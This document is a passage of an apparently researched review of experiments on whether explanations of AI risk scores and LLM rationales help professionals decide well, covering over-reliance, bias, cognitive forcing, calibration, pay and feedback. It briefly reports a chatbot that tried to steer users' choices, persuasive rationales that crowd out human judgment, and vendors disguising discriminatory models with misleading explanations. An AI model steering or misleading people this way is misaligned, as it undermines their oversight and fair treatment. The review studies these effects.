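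A safer design gives the language model the attribution and asks it only to put the numbers into words. Someone can then check the text against the 15 and 10 points in the attribution. The model may still add that Maya "is struggling to afford college", although nobody has established that this is why she missed a payment.

If a language model produced both the score and the rationale, there may be no short formula to check the rationale against. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for examining the internal activity of such systems. Huang and colleagues imagine a hiring manager using these methods to find out whether a résumé screener relies on names, but they found that most existing tools serve expert auditors.

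Feature attributions can also misrepresent the model. LIME, another common method, varies a person's facts slightly and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. For one typical person in data on pension savings, Georgiades and Varnava found that this formula missed the model's prediction by 9.4%. When SHAP and LIME explained the same model's prediction for a typical person in the Pennsylvania data, SHAP ranked being under 35 as the most important fact, while LIME ranked being Black first. A vendor can also deliberately disguise a discriminatory model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite research in which SHAP and LIME produced explanations that made discriminatory models look innocent.

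### Showing what the score has already counted

Explanations might improve decisions by showing which facts the score already includes. A line reading "missed payment: +15" would have kept Leo's advisor from counting the missed payment twice. If so, readers should adjust the score less for facts they see in the explanation and more for facts they know the model lacks. The benefit should be largest when a professional knows some things that the model uses and some that it doesn't.

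On this account, an explanation has to be faithful. If the score already reflects a missed payment that Maya's advisor knows about, but the rationale mentions only attendance, the advisor will probably count the payment twice. The explanation also has to be fairly complete, so a counterfactual that mentions one fact should help less than a full attribution. A plain list of the model's inputs might help almost as much as either.

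### Letting the reader verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For example, if a system reports only that a maze has a way out, a person would have to solve the maze to be sure. If the system also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a passage stating that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a reader confirm an answer about his birthplace, provided the source is reliable.

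Most attributions do not allow this. A system that calls a film review positive might highlight its praise for the special effects. Those words are positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader would have to read all of it to find out. A wrong answer can thus come with a reasonable explanation, and a reader who rejects an answer because its explanation is bad may be rejecting a correct one.

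Fok and Weld therefore predict that explanations will help a person and a system together outperform either alone (*complementarity*) in tasks where answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, and rarely elsewhere. They developed this account to explain published experiments, so its fit with those experiments supports it less than correctly predicting new results would. They also hold that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer (*faithfulness*). For example, a path drawn through a maze is just as useful if the system found the exit some other way.

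Two students with identical records will get the same risk score and the same explanation, but one may leave college while the other stays. Nothing computed from those records can show an advisor which prediction will be wrong. She can still check the inputs. If the explanation lists a missed payment and she knows that the college's own aid office paid late, she has a good reason to discount the score.

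### Making a check cheaper than deferring

Even people who could verify an answer may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice between accepting the system's answer, doing the task alone and using the explanation to check the answer. People weigh the effort each option takes against what they gain from being right. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

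Many explanations don't save effort. If a system estimates the calories in a photographed meal and gives a figure for each ingredient as its explanation, judging those figures takes about as long as estimating the meal. But easier checks could matter a great deal in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters. With a tool of precision 2, halving the effort per check from 0.2 to 0.1 would lead the recruiter to check 80% of applicants instead of 60%, and her accuracy would rise from 96% to 99%.

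The account makes predictions that do not follow from verification alone. Explanations should reduce over-reliance more when the task is harder, because doing it alone then takes more effort. People should also over-rely less when a correct answer pays better. The same information should reduce over-reliance more when it is in a form that is quicker to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in maze experiments, in which some participants saw the suggested path as a coloured line and others as written directions ("left, up, right, up").

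An advisor needs to talk with a student to check the student's risk score, even if the score comes with an explanation. The explanation might shorten that conversation, because an advisor who knows about a missed payment can ask about money first.

### Persuading the reader

On the rival account, people find reasons convincing whether or not the score is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as an explanation's power to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the model is correct or the explanation is faithful. An advisor who reads that Maya has missed a payment and has low grades may think "that makes sense" and stop there, and she would think so even if Maya were certain to stay.

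An explanation that only persuades people to follow a model more often can still raise their accuracy, so its effect is easy to mistake for better understanding. Ana, from the earlier example, switched to the model's answer in 60% of the cases where they disagreed, and was right about 76 of 100 students. Suppose an explanation persuades her to switch in 80% of those cases, regardless of whether the model is right. She now accepts 16 of the model's 20 good predictions in those cases and 8 of its 10 bad ones, and is right about 78 students. She is no better at telling good predictions from bad ones, and if the model were less accurate than she is, the same explanation would have lowered her accuracy.

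The table sets out what each account predicts.

| Account | Effect on following the score | When the effect should be largest | Effect of a convincing but false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts already counted | Depends on whether the model used what the reader knows | The reader's knowledge partly overlaps with the model's | Causes wrong adjustments |
| Verification | More often when it is right, less often when it is wrong | Answers are hard to find but easy to confirm | Harmless if the reader can still check the answer |
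| Checking cost | Less often when it is wrong | The task is hard, the check is quick and accuracy pays | Harmless if it still makes checking cheap |
| Persuasion | More often, whether it is right or wrong | The reasons match what the reader already believes | As strong as that of a true one |

To tell these accounts apart, researchers need separate rates for right and wrong predictions, as in Ana's case, and a record of what people knew that the model did not. It would be especially useful to test a sham explanation, such as showing advisors Maya's score with reasons from another student's file. If they follow the score just as readily as with her real reasons, the explanation is persuading them even when it tells them nothing about her.

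## What explanations do to reliance

Most experiments on explanations report only how accurate people's final decisions were. By that measure, explanations add very little to the advice they accompany. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). All used classification tasks, in which each answer is either right or wrong.

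People who received explained advice outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who received unexplained advice by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy at a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explained advice would raise accuracy by about five points, and the explanation would account for roughly one of them.

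Even one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not say how they had divided people into groups. The gain from explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05 where the risk was low. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall gain to 0.07, which could be due to chance.

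The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these estimates are too imprecise to rank the three. On this evidence, a college has little reason to prefer a bar chart of feature attributions to a "What if?" panel of counterfactuals.

An earlier meta-analysis reached almost the same estimate with far less data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found a gain of 0.07 from nine articles, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results varied so much that the researchers expected the true effect in a new setting to fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. If the standard deviation is again 10 points, an explanation could lower accuracy by about six points in one setting and raise it by about seven in another.

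### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Explanations are supposed to help people and models correct each other's mistakes, so that they do better together than either does alone (complementarity). This rarely happens. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons, mostly involving traditional AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Ana's results fit this pattern. She judged 70 students correctly on her own and 76 with a model's help, while the model alone judged 80 correctly.

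*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The update excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are more relevant to risk scores.

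*AutoAnalysis* also found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002). This seems to contradict Haag, but *AutoAnalysis* compared results across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag compared people who had explanations with people who did the same task without them, which is a better test of what the explanation adds.

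### More agreement, right or wrong

A small average effect can result from two larger effects that nearly cancel out. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accepting more bad advice offset the benefit of accepting more good advice, so their accuracy did not improve.

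The medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues gained 4.3 percentage points of accuracy from explanations when the AI was right and lost 4.6 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the overall change in accuracy is

4.3 × *p* − 4.6 × (1 − *p*)

This is zero when the AI is right about 52% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would add 2.5 points, even though the students had become no better at spotting its mistakes. The calculation assumes that the two effects don't change with the AI's accuracy, which may not be true.

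The same formula shows that explanations can make advisors less accurate about some groups of students. Suppose a college's model is right about 80% of students overall but only 45% of transfer students. The same explanations would lower advisors' accuracy for transfer students by 0.6 points while raising it for everyone else.

Khanna and colleagues also measured over-trust, estimating that people treated explained AI as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. Researchers can infer a figure like this from people's decisions, without asking how much they trust the system. In a choice between two answers, someone whose evidence is independent of the AI's should switch to its answer only if the AI's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own. The confidence level below which people switch therefore shows how accurate they think the AI is.

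Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a student overestimates its accuracy by 15.2 points, treating it as right 90.2% of the time. She is 80% sure of a diagnosis, and the AI gives the only alternative. Her confidence puts the odds at 4 to 1 for her diagnosis, and the AI's true accuracy counts 3 to 1 against it, so it still has a 57% chance of being correct. But she counts the AI's answer as about 9 to 1 against her diagnosis, so she switches to an answer with a 43% chance of being correct. Someone who is 60% sure should switch even at the AI's true accuracy, and someone who is 95% sure will keep their answer despite the over-trust. The over-trust therefore harms people whose confidence is between 75% and 90%, who have fairly good reasons for their own answer.

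### Predicting crime before trial

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai tested several explanations of the same risk score in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023). They recruited 559 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial. The profiles included all six facts the model used and the defendant's race and gender.

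One group of participants saw only the profile, and another also saw the model's score. The remaining four groups saw the score with an explanation. Two of them received feature attributions, which ranked all the facts for one group and named only the facts that most raised and most lowered the score for the other. The last two groups received three counterfactuals, which could change any of the six facts for one group but only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge for the other.

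The table gives each group's prediction score, which is one minus the average squared error, so higher is better. The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each group closed. The score for unaided people is calculated from the other figures.

| What people saw | Prediction score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | about 0.71 | 0% |
| Unexplained score | 0.76 | 56% |
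| Score and all facts in order of influence | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and the strongest fact each way | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and restricted counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |
| The model alone | 0.80 | 100% |

All four groups did slightly worse with an explanation than with the score alone, although the study does not establish that the explanations did any harm.

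When the model was wrong, only the varied counterfactuals helped people do better than with the unexplained score. Since this group was no more accurate overall, it probably lost about as much accuracy when the model was right. Seeing three ways to reverse a score may make any score seem unreliable, so that people discount it whether or not it is correct. One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why".

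Participants mostly rated the explanations as at least moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not predict more accurately. Participants' confidence in their predictions was also unrelated to their accuracy.

### Loans and job applicants

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared explanations of individual predictions with more general descriptions of a model's rules. They reanalysed two online experiments, one in which 146 people decided on loan applications and another in which 96 people screened job applicants. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and one of the two kinds of explanation.

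When the AI was right, people who saw feature attributions made more correct decisions. The regression implies a rise from 49% to 59% when the AI was unsure and from 73% to 81% when it was confident, though the paper's text describes the gain as about 6%. The AI's stated confidence had a larger effect than the explanation.

When the AI was both wrong and unsure, attributions led people who reported less enjoyment of hard thinking to copy its mistakes less often, and those who reported more enjoyment to copy them more often. Perhaps the second group studied the reasons more closely and found them convincing. But the result is based on 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). The paper is also inconsistent about how common copying was. The text gives rates between 11% and 28%, while the regression table implies rates between 62% and 81% for the hiring task.

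The analysis gives some reason to choose individual attributions over general rules. But because no group saw recommendations without explanations, it cannot show whether either type of explanation would help a recruiter do better than the recommendation alone.

A different experiment on judging candidates did include such a group. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants assessed each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and then decided again. Showing the reasoning increased trust but led participants to rely less on knowledge that only they had. Tom's recruiter knows that he is moving to another city, and a well-argued case for hiring him could lead her to give that fact less weight.

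### German HR managers

The 410 human resources managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment first saw a candidate ranking without explanations, and then each saw one of the three versions with explanations. They rated both screens on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also judged five factual statements about what each screen showed, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

All three explanations raised the managers' ratings, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. They mostly did not improve the managers' understanding, and the list of general ranking criteria made it worse. The table groups the managers by how they rated their own knowledge of AI and shows their average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation.

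| Self-rated AI knowledge | Important features | "What if?" panel | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.73 → 2.17 |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20 |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35 | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The one large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, may partly be a return to a more normal score. That group had by far the lowest score on the plain screen, even though managers were randomly assigned to the explanation they would see next. Before seeing any explanation, managers who rated their AI knowledge highly understood the screen less well than those who rated it poorly.

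Understanding may have dropped because the right answer for some statements was "you can't tell", and a screen with more text may make people think they can. But no group saw the plain screen twice, so the drop may also have come from managers being tired or careless by the second round.

Kalff and Simbeck did not ask the managers to choose candidates, so the experiment provides no evidence on reliance. Its main value is in showing that managers trusted the explained rankings more without understanding them better. An employer that tested its software with a satisfaction survey would have counted all three explanations as a success.

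### A written reason to reject

Language models can write a fluent rationale for any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such rationales in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas that address social problems. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real submissions. One group had no AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

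The Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 community screeners without expertise among the 228 evaluators, though some reports describe all of them as experienced. A decision counted as good if it matched the judgment of a separate panel of experts, and nobody knows which of the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to choose what it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a written rationale increased compliance further but, according to both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper, did not make decisions more accurate. It is less clear whether people with a rationale still did better than people with no AI, because the versions differ. According to the 2025 abstract, they did. According to the 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*,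 unexplained recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not.

The later version also reports that evaluators who were given a rationale made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects bad advice, and turned down more ideas that the expert panel wanted to advance. The researchers attribute this to evaluators reading the persuasive text instead of checking the submission themselves.

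The overall rate of agreement with the AI would have hidden most of the effect of showing a rationale. According to a summary for business readers, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, people agreed with about 75% of recommendations whether or not they saw a rationale. In the group that never saw the recommendations, people's judgments matched the AI's 54% of the time. If these figures are right, the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed. An evaluator who follows five more recommendations to reject an idea and five fewer to advance one has the same agreement rate, but rejects ten more ideas.

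Recruiters may be just as vulnerable, because they too reject most of what they read and seldom learn which rejections were mistakes. If a language model writes that Tom's job history "suggests limited commitment", his recruiter can copy that into her notes as a reason to reject him, but she would have to find her own reason to keep him in consideration.

### Noticing a biased model

An explanation of one person's score is poorly suited to exposing discrimination, though supporters of explanations often hope it will. Bias is usually a pattern across many people. Suppose a hiring model subtracts points for gaps in employment, and women have more gaps because they more often care for children. Each woman's explanation will mention the gap but not her sex, and many recruiters would consider the gap a fair reason for a lower score.

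Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested explanations of a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and made mistakes that followed gender stereotypes. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced each prediction. Participants overrode more of the stereotyped predictions when the highlighted words were associated with gender, but went along with the stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reported this work as a challenge to the belief that transparency makes decisions fairer.

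Participants reacted to how the reasons looked, which is a poor guide to whether the model treats men and women alike. A vendor could therefore make a biased model look acceptable by removing the most suspicious words from its inputs, as long as the model could still infer gender from the rest.

Statistics about whole groups address the problem more directly. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for checking an algorithm that suggests vacancies to jobseekers. The dashboard compares groups on four measures of fairness, such as how often each group receives a suggestion. They created records with known biases for 10,000 fictional candidates, then asked 35 HR employees and 35 jobseekers to choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most.

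Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. Only time spent on the task significantly predicted success. People who understood the measures better were no more likely to succeed, probably because the dashboard showed each group's score with a colour, so finding the worst one required little more than reading the dashboard.

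That may be enough to raise an alarm, but deciding what to do about a bias takes more understanding. After using the dashboard, participants scored a median of 43% on a test of how it worked. How well they thought they understood it depended much more on their prior familiarity with fairness measures than on their test scores. The study also had no group without the dashboard, so it does not show how many people would have found the bias from a plain table of numbers.

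Another approach is to warn people about bias while they are deciding. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 members of the public decided whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. The researchers gave prisoners of different races and sexes the same criminal histories, so any difference in how participants treated the groups was a sign of bias. Participants made decisions alone, with a simulated AI, and with the same kind of AI plus a chart of its supposed ethnic bias.

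People were significantly less biased with the chart than when they worked alone, but only marginally less biased than when they had the AI without a chart. The AI's recommendations were balanced between groups, so following them would make anyone's decisions fairer.

The charts also contained no real information about the AI, because their bias figures were randomly generated. Anything they added must have come from reminding people that bias was possible. Such a reminder can be useful, but a college could display one at the top of the screen without explaining any scores.

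Reminders of bias may also lead people to adjust scores without knowing how large the adjustment should be. In the pretrial experiment, people lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, and some wrote that they expected algorithms to be racist. The difference was 0.15 points on the 10-point scale when scores were unexplained and 0.59 points when they came with varied counterfactuals. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues found that none of the explanations significantly narrowed the racial gap in how often participants wrongly rated people as high risk.

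### Which account of explanations fits best

The experiments measured such different things that only some of them can separate the four accounts of how explanations work.

| Task | Effect when the advice was right | Effect when it was wrong | What people thought of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | More accurate | Less accurate | Acted as if it were 15.2 points more accurate than it was |
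| Pretrial risk | No separate figure | Better, but only with varied counterfactuals | Moderately useful |
| Loans and job applicants | More accurate than with general rules | Depended on the person | No figure |
| Innovation proposals | No separate figure | More good ideas rejected | No figure |
| Hiring dashboard | Not measured | Not measured | Higher ratings |

The idea that explanations persuade people fits more of the results than any other account. It predicts that people will follow explained advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, as Bansal's participants and the medical students did. It also explains why the HR managers' ratings rose while their understanding did not. The varied counterfactuals are the clearest exception. They helped when the model was wrong, but they may have done so by making every score less convincing.

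The results are also consistent with the verification account, in which explanations help only where people can use them to confirm an answer. None of these explanations let anyone confirm whether a defendant would reoffend or an applicant would do the job well, so the account predicts a gain close to zero. It does not explain why people followed bad advice more often, so the two accounts work best together. When people cannot verify the advice, explanations mainly serve to persuade them.

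Explanations can reduce over-reliance. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, they did so when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested path quick to check. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself. Few explanations of risk scores are simpler than the task they are meant to help with.

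People may also skip explanations when they most need to read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the attention people gave to an explanation depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was. An advisor who already thinks Maya is likely to leave will probably glance at a red flag without reading the explanation. If the advisor and the model are both wrong, the explanation is unlikely to correct the advisor's mistake.

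The idea that explanations help by showing which facts a score has already counted remains almost untested. In the pretrial experiment, people could see every fact the model used, so they had nothing to gain from learning which ones those were. They also had no private information about the defendants. Leo's advisor, however, knows about a missed payment but not whether the model counted it. The small average effect of explanations therefore does not show whether a line reading "missed payment: +15" would help her. The crowding out of people's own knowledge in the candidate experiment suggests that it might not.

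### How far the results apply to professionals

Many of these participants had little reason to check the advice. The people who judged pretrial cases earned $2.40 for 30 predictions, and those in the candidate experiment earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. If people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right, such small rewards will make them accept advice too readily. Professionals have more at stake but often less time, so it is hard to say whether they would accept advice more or less readily. *AutoAnalysis* also found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so their results may not apply equally to professionals.

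Professional experience does not seem to prevent people from misreading an explanation. The HR managers in Germany misunderstood their screens, and the HR employees who used the fairness dashboard did no better than the jobseekers. Among those employees, years of experience were unrelated to whether they found the bias.

Wan and colleagues found that employment counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation contradicted what they already believed. This is the evidence closest to an advisor's work, though it covers only six job centres. It fits the persuasion account, which holds that reasons work best on people who already agree with them. For example, a counsellor who thinks older jobseekers struggle may dismiss a correct score because the explanation lists a client's age as an advantage.

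Almost all of these studies also lasted a single session. On the fairness dashboard, people's median test score rose from 40% to 43% in about 17 minutes of use. An advisor who reads hundreds of explanations a term might come to understand the model much better than any participant did. She might learn that a single late payment changes the score a lot, and start checking with the aid office whenever she sees one. She might just as easily stop reading the explanations early in the term.

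## Other ways to change how scores are used

An institution that cannot explain a score, or finds that explaining it makes little difference, can still change how professionals use it. It can change when they see the score, what the screen shows about the score's accuracy, how they are paid and trained, or which cases they receive.

### Deciding before seeing the score

An advisor who sees a red flag first may read the rest of the file looking for reasons to agree with it. The college could hide the flag until she has recorded her own prediction, then show it and let her revise. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think about the case.

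*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave them suggestions with explanations, but it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. In some rounds, the suggestion appeared at once. In others, participants first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

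When the AI was wrong, participants picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time if they had to take one of the extra steps. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The extra steps did not make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with an extra step and 72% without one, so they rejected some good advice along with the bad. They also considered the system more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, but other people improved almost as much at finding the right ingredient.

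An experiment on student dropout found the opposite effect. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest had to make their own first.

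The paper's results show that deciding first made over-reliance worse. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high among people who decided first, and they took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. The abstract reports only that there was no evidence that deciding first reduced over-reliance.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues combined the results for all three steps and found no significant differences among them, so they did not show that deciding first works on its own. Their AI made mistakes that people could spot by checking the photograph again, whereas nobody can tell from a student's grades that a prediction of dropout is wrong. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's advice. But their result depends on only four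 wrong predictions, so it needs repeating with more cases.

Other evidence is mixed too. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they made their own decision first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not counter biased AI advice. The paper also reports a test in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Warnings during the conversation cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, but warnings that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Each group had only 30 people, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

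A college may still want advisors to make a prediction before they see the flag for a while, because this shows how often a flag changes an advisor's mind. Spillner and colleagues recommend this two-step design for studying such changes and suggest that a single step may suit everyday work better.

### Stating accuracy and confidence

A screen can show how accurate the scores are overall, or how confident the model is in its score for one person. Overall accuracy helps a professional judge how much weight to give the scores on average. Confidence levels for each case can help her rely on the score more for some people than for others, if those levels match how often the model is right.

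In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, sometimes with a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o. When they knew only that about 65% of the statements were true, they judged 68.9% correctly. Seeing the probability raised this to 72.3%. A simpler display that sorted statements into three bands and showed only each band's average probability did just as well, at 72.5%. Colleges that use coloured bands may therefore lose little accuracy, but they should print each band's percentage, because the participants saw figures such as 24%, 57% and 81% rather than colours.

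Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgment would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their tendency to underrate the AI would have added only 0.1. People like these may benefit more from learning how accurate they are than from learning how accurate the tool is. Professionals may differ, since the earlier X-ray study found no such overconfidence among radiologists.

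Describing a tool as accurate can also make people defer to it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarizes earlier research in which people often failed to question systems they saw as highly reliable. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. This is sensible if the ratings are justified, but a model can give confident, wrong predictions about people who rarely appear in its training records.

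In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, adding a line that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

The wording of the advice can also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African American or Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. A college could print "high risk of leaving" without adding "call this student", but advisors may ignore correct flags just as easily.

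### Pay and accountability

If professionals accept a score because checking it is not worth the effort, better incentives might make them check. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person will accept a tool's answer if

tool's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − *λ* ÷ (*γ* + *β*)

Here *λ* is the effort of working out the answer, *γ* is the reward for a correct decision and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a recruiter would be right 80% of the time on her own, with *γ* + *β* = 10 and *λ* = 1. She will accept the answer of any tool that is at least 70% accurate, even though her own judgment may be better. A bonus for working out the right answer herself would reduce the gap between 70% and 80%.

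Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

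| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed people's behaviour, but not always as intended. People who could earn a bonus on every photograph often chose to solve the photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. One participant admitted doing this to collect the money. Both bonuses also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer outright on photographs where the AI was usually better than they were.

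The gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus is doubtful. Accuracy rose most, from 50% to 57%, on photographs where people usually beat the AI. The paper's p-values look too small for groups of 60 people, and the overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations could easily be chance in groups of that size. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they averaged roughly 15 correct answers, compared with 16 for people without a bonus.

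Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that bonuses are harder to use where outcomes appear slowly or staff earn fixed salaries. Both conditions are common in advising and hiring. A bonus based on retention would also reward an advisor for keeping a student who would be better off transferring.

Accountability can also affect whether people follow a score, without any change in pay. An employer that asks recruiters to explain in writing why they overrode a score could also ask them to explain a random sample of the cases where they agreed with it, so that agreeing is not always easier. Making people answer for bad outcomes can push them towards following the score, as Albright suggests happened with Kentucky's judges.

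### Practice with feedback

Professionals could learn when to rely on a score by seeing how earlier predictions turned out, but most experiments don't let them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that were told the right answer after each case.

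People working with AI did better in studies that gave them feedback. Without feedback, they did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With feedback, they did 0.12 better, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers: people did 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. People may need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to believe.

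However, none of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that made the tasks easier to learn. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons had both feedback and explanations.

Feedback is not always enough to prevent overconfidence. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the right answer after every statement, yet 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Feedback can also lead people to abandon a good model, as Dietvorst's participants did after seeing one make mistakes.

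Berger, Burton and colleagues note that people learn poorly from feedback that is noisy or delayed, and in hiring and advising it is usually both. A recruiter waits a year to learn whether Tom stayed, and Nadia's advisor waits until next term to learn whether she enrolled. Neither finds out what would have happened after a different decision. Small numbers add to the noise. If 35% of red-flagged students leave, an advisor with 20 of them will usually see between 3 and 11 leave, so after one year she could estimate the risk at anywhere from 15% to 55%.

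A college could pool results from all its advisors, or have them practise on old files with known outcomes. The files would give them quick feedback on how much weight the score deserves compared with the written record. But advisors can't learn from the files how far to trust what a student tells them, because there is no student to talk to.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Another approach is to never show people the score. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if not, a second person, who also works without AI advice, breaks the tie.

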